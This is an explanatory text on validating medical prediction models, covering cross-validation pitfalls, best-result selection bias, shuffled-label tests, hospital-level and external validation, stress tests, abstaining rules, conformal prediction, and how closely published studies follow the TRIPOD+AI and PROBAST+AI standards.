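The figures in the middle column come from rules with only three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan checked the corrected method with a different kind of rule, repeatedly splitting each data set in two. The error estimated by cross-validation on one part, with the genes chosen again each time, was close to the error on the other part.

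In the breast cancer study that Simon re-examined, the researchers kept the number of errors among patients with metastases the same in both analyses, so the rise from 12 to 18 errors among the 44 disease-free patients was not offset by fewer errors in the other group.

### Reporting only the best result

Correct cross-validation can still mislead if an analyst tries many methods and reports the one with the lowest error. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this effect with 124 variants of ten common methods. The variants differed in how they chose genes, how many they chose and how they set their adjustable numbers. Boulesteix and Strobl randomly reassigned the class labels in two cancer data sets 20 times, so that no rule could do better than guessing, and cross-validated every variant each time.

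| Error | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common class | 35% | 49% |
| Shuffled labels, median of all variants | 43% | 52% |
| Shuffled labels, best variant (median of 20 shuffles) | 31% | 41% |
| Real labels, best variant | 11% | About 6% |

Reporting only the best variant would typically have given an error of 31 per cent on the colon data, even though there was nothing to learn. Most of this bias came from choosing among the ten methods. With the number of genes and the way of choosing them fixed, the best error was still 34 per cent. Luck on a small sample can explain a gap of this size. An error rate measured on 62 cases has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the best of ten independent results would on average fall about 10 points below the mean.

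The same luck can hide how much a small sample worsens the rules. When Boulesteix and Strobl used the real labels but only 60 per cent of the colon samples, the lowest estimated error stayed at 12 or 13 per cent. Individual rules got worse, but their estimated errors also varied more, which kept the lowest one down.

Their preferred remedy is to hold back a validation set until the analyst has chosen a rule, which they consider practical with about 150 cases or more. Another is nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the settings and an outer round tests the whole procedure, including the choice of settings.

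### The shuffled-label test

A reader with the data and the code can use the same idea to check a published result:

1. Keep the features as they are and reassign the class labels at random.
2. Rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of features, settings and method, and record the error it would have reported.
3. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the error from the real labels.

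When the labels are shuffled at random, a sound test of a single method should give an error rate close to that of guessing. When Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels in the colon data, the flawed procedure gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10 per cent with eight. The corrected procedure gave 40 to 45 per cent.

The shuffled results can also serve as a baseline. Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting that gene data reduced the lowest error on the colon samples from 31 to 11 per cent. This comparison accounts for the number of methods tried, provided the analyst reruns all of them on each shuffle. If the features are worthless, the real error has a 1 in 21 chance of being lower than all 20 shuffled errors, the strongest result that 20 shuffles can give. With 99 shuffles, the chance is 1 in 100.

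The reader should shuffle the labels between patients, not between scans, so that all of a patient's scans still share one label. A rule that recognises patients will then still have a low error, which exposes the fault. Shuffling scan by scan would hide it.

The shuffling test cannot detect a shortcut, because shuffling the class labels also breaks the shortcut's link with the class. The ovarian cancer data that Baggerly and colleagues re-examined would pass easily, since the differences in laboratory processing matched the real diagnoses and would not match shuffled ones.

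Readers can seldom test a published rule themselves. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) examined 3,967 articles on medical prediction models and found that 12.2 per cent shared their code. Of the 380 code collections they could inspect, 37 per cent included at least a sample of the data.

### Leaving out a whole hospital, year or region

An analyst whose cases come from several hospitals can leave out one hospital at a time, build a rule on the others and test it on the one left out. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a study that did this to predict heart failure, using data on 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England. The analyst still builds the final rule on all the data, as *Developing clinical prediction models* advises. If the cases span several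 years, it makes more sense to build the rule on earlier years and test it on later ones, because in practice a rule is applied to cases that come after those it was built on.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) tested ways to estimate how well rules for classifying heart recordings would perform at new sources. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated this performance, even when the learning set already contained several sources. Holding out whole sources for testing removed almost all of this bias, but the estimates varied more.

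*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports such a test of rules for diagnosing respiratory infections at seven hospitals in the Chinese province of Sichuan. The average AUC was 0.770 in ordinary testing and 0.684 at hospitals absent from the learning set, so the rules lost nearly a third of their advantage over guessing. The average was 0.65 at a children's hospital in Chengdu and 0.74 at a general hospital in Ya'an. The researchers call the test only "quasi-external" because all seven hospitals used the same surveillance protocol and laboratory procedures over the same period.

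A rule's average performance at a few hospitals is also a poor guide to its performance at the next one. If its AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.03, tests at seven hospitals would determine the average to within about 0.03, but the AUC at an eighth could easily differ from that average by up to 0.08. Even this assumes that the eighth hospital is similar to the others. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models for heart disease, warns that testing a rule on each centre in turn, after learning it from the rest, does not guarantee its performance in settings absent from the data. A rule could pass all seven tests by relying on a shortcut that works at those hospitals but fails elsewhere.

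### External validation

External validation can reach such settings, but its value depends on which cases it uses. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) advises that test data should represent the population in which the rule will be used. A data set from another country is external, but it may not show how well the rule would work in the hospital that wants to buy it. That hospital would learn most from applying the finished rule, with its cut-off, to every patient for whom doctors would have consulted it. The rule should use only information available at the time of that consultation, and the people who determine the true classes should not know its predictions.

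The AUC depends only on how the rule ranks patients, so it is not enough for such a test. If a rule gives every patient double their true risk, its AUC doesn't change, but a cut-off of 10 per cent will flag people whose true risk is 5 per cent. Testers therefore also need to check calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

Small external tests are very imprecise. When patients without the disease far outnumber the m patients who have it, a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives an AUC of A a standard error of about

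A × √((1 − A) / ((1 + A)m)).

| Patients with the disease | 95% range around an observed AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 39 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| 125 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Once a test includes many patients without the disease, adding more hardly helps. Zech and colleagues had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia from Indiana, so they could not have measured a drop of 0.05 reliably there, however many patients without pneumonia they added. For a disease that affects 1 per cent of patients, finding 125 cases takes about 12,500 patients. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) deals with calculations of this kind.

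Even a large external test covers only one place and period. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, which concerns patients with bleeding around the brain, concludes that the result can depend heavily on which data the testers choose. Collins and colleagues go further, writing that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A good result supports using the rule in the place where it was tested, and in other places to the extent that they are similar.

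### Stress tests

A stress test can isolate one cause of a rule's poor performance at a new hospital. The tester changes a suspected shortcut and keeps the rest of the case the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the left-right markers on two X-rays. Harder patients or different labelling standards cannot explain a change in the prediction, because the patient is the same before and after the edit.

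Paired cases also make the test precise. If an analyst swaps the markers on 200 randomly chosen X-rays and no classification changes, the 3/n calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent for the share of similar X-rays on which a swap would change the classification. The rule may still rely on a feature the analyst didn't edit, such as the position of the shoulders. If a classification does change, the marker may not be the cause, because the edit may have damaged part of the lung or left visible traces.

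Researchers can remove the relevant content from images to look for shortcuts they have not thought of. If a network still detects pneumonia better than chance with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something else in the image. This test does not show how much the network relies on that other information when the lungs are visible.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have used stress tests in medical imaging, language tasks and clinical prediction. It also describes a related check by Hinns and colleagues, who compare the explanations for the predictions of several models trained with the same procedure. If models with equal scores rely on different features, at least some of them may fail when conditions change. This check, like the repeated training runs of D'Amour and colleagues, can miss a shortcut that all the models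 use.

### Rules that decline to answer

A rule need not classify every case. If a mistake is ten times as bad as referring a patient to a doctor, the rule should refer the patient whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent. But the rule's estimate of that chance comes from its learning set and can be far off for cases unlike those in the set.

Suppose a rule calculates the odds of flu as e^(2(t − 38)), where t is the patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. At 38 degrees the probability is 50 per cent, and at 40 it is 98 per cent. If a nurse enters a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, 98.6, the rule will give a probability of almost 100 per cent. Rejecting temperatures outside the range in the learning set would prevent this mistake, but rejecting only uncertain predictions would not.

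When cases have many features, a program can measure how far a new case lies from the nearest learning cases and withhold a prediction if that distance is greater than for 99 per cent of held-out cases. It will also withhold predictions for about 1 per cent of ordinary cases. This check only detects cases with unusual features. It would have been useless for the clinic with the rule "no A, therefore B", because that rule uses only whether a person has A, and on that feature people without A are the same inside and outside the clinic.

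A rule can also seem better than it is if it declines to judge hard cases. Suppose a rule is wrong for 30 per cent of the hardest fifth of cases and 5 per cent of the rest, which makes its overall error 10 per cent. If it declines the hardest fifth, its reported error falls to 5 per cent, although it is no more accurate on any case. Its users need to know how many cases it declines, which ones, and how well doctors deal with them.

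### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. It guarantees how often the set will contain the true class. The usual version works with any finished rule that assigns a probability to each class:

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in building the rule. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the rule assigned to its true class.
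2. To include the true class with probability 1 − α, set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new case, include every class whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 99 labelled cases and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). So it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. This holds even for a poor rule, though a poor rule will produce larger sets.

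The 90 per cent is an average over all new cases and all possible choices of the 99. For a particular 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. The average can also hide low coverage in one group. If the sets cover 95 per cent of nine-tenths of the population and 45 per cent of the remaining tenth, the overall coverage is still 90 per cent.

Predictions that name a single class can also be less reliable than the overall figure. In a yes/no diagnosis, a set that contains both classes always includes the true one but gives no diagnosis. If 90 per cent of all sets include the true class, and half of all sets contain both classes, the other half must miss the true class 20 per cent of the time.

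The argument about rankings no longer holds when the population shifts. Suppose a clinic calibrates its sets in summer, when 5 per cent of patients have flu. The sets cover 52 per cent of patients with flu and 92 per cent of the others, which gives an overall coverage of 90 per cent. In winter, when half of the patients have flu, the same sets cover only 72 per cent of patients.

The clinic can prevent this loss by setting a separate threshold for each class, which gives 90 per cent coverage within each class no matter how common flu becomes. For covariate shift, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the scores by q(x)/p(x) restores the guarantee if the weights are correct. Neither method helps when the link between features and class changes. At the clinic that sees only people with A or B, the set containing only B would cover every patient without A, but it would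 cover only half of the people without A in the population.

### Do published studies follow the standards?

Two international standards now address many of these issues for medical prediction. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that a published study should report. Under it, researchers should describe how representative their data are, justify the sample size, identify differences between the learning and test data, and report performance with confidence intervals. Collins and colleagues say that it is not a tool for judging quality. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) serves that purpose with 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

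Several of the questions address mistakes described above. One is whether researchers who used cross-validation repeated every step of building the model, which would have caught the error Ambroise and McLachlan measured. Another is whether anyone who assessed the features knew the outcome, as the people who judged the charisma of past presidential candidates did.

Reviews suggest that many studies still fall short of the reporting standard. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies, all of which included an external validation. Those using machine learning met 28.4 per cent of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, while those using conventional statistics met 38.1 per cent of the items in the older TRIPOD checklist. No study fully reported a sample size calculation. Most of the studies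 were published in 2020 or 2021, before TRIPOD+AI existed, so the lower figure is weak evidence of whether researchers ignore it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, found average adherence of 60 per cent. This figure is hard to compare with the one for COVID-19 because reviewers may score partly reported items differently. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system for such comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found that 38 reported calibration and only three had tested their model on patients as they arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* found that fewer than one in five abstracts of joint replacement research gave performance with a confidence interval.

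Sounack and colleagues found that 29.7 per cent of 2025 articles citing TRIPOD+AI shared their code, compared with 11.8 per cent of those citing only the older TRIPOD checklist, which has no item on code. The new checklist may have prompted some researchers to share, but researchers who cite it may also work in fields or publish in journals where sharing is more common. These reviews measure how fully researchers report their work, and a fully reported rule can still fail at another hospital.

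### Which test can reveal which failure?

| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases or full cross-validation | Overfitting | Any difference between the source and the target |
| Shuffled labels | Test cases that influenced the rule; reporting only the best result | Shortcuts |
| Leaving out a whole source | Shortcuts that differ between sources | Shortcuts common to all the sources |
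| External validation | A drop in the place and period tested | Drops elsewhere or later; moderate drops, if few patients have the disease |
| Stress test | Reliance on the feature that was changed | Reliance on features nobody suspected |
| Check for unfamiliar cases | Cases with features unlike those in the learning set | A changed link between familiar features and the class |
| Conformal prediction | Cases in which the rule cannot separate the classes | Loss of coverage after a shift |
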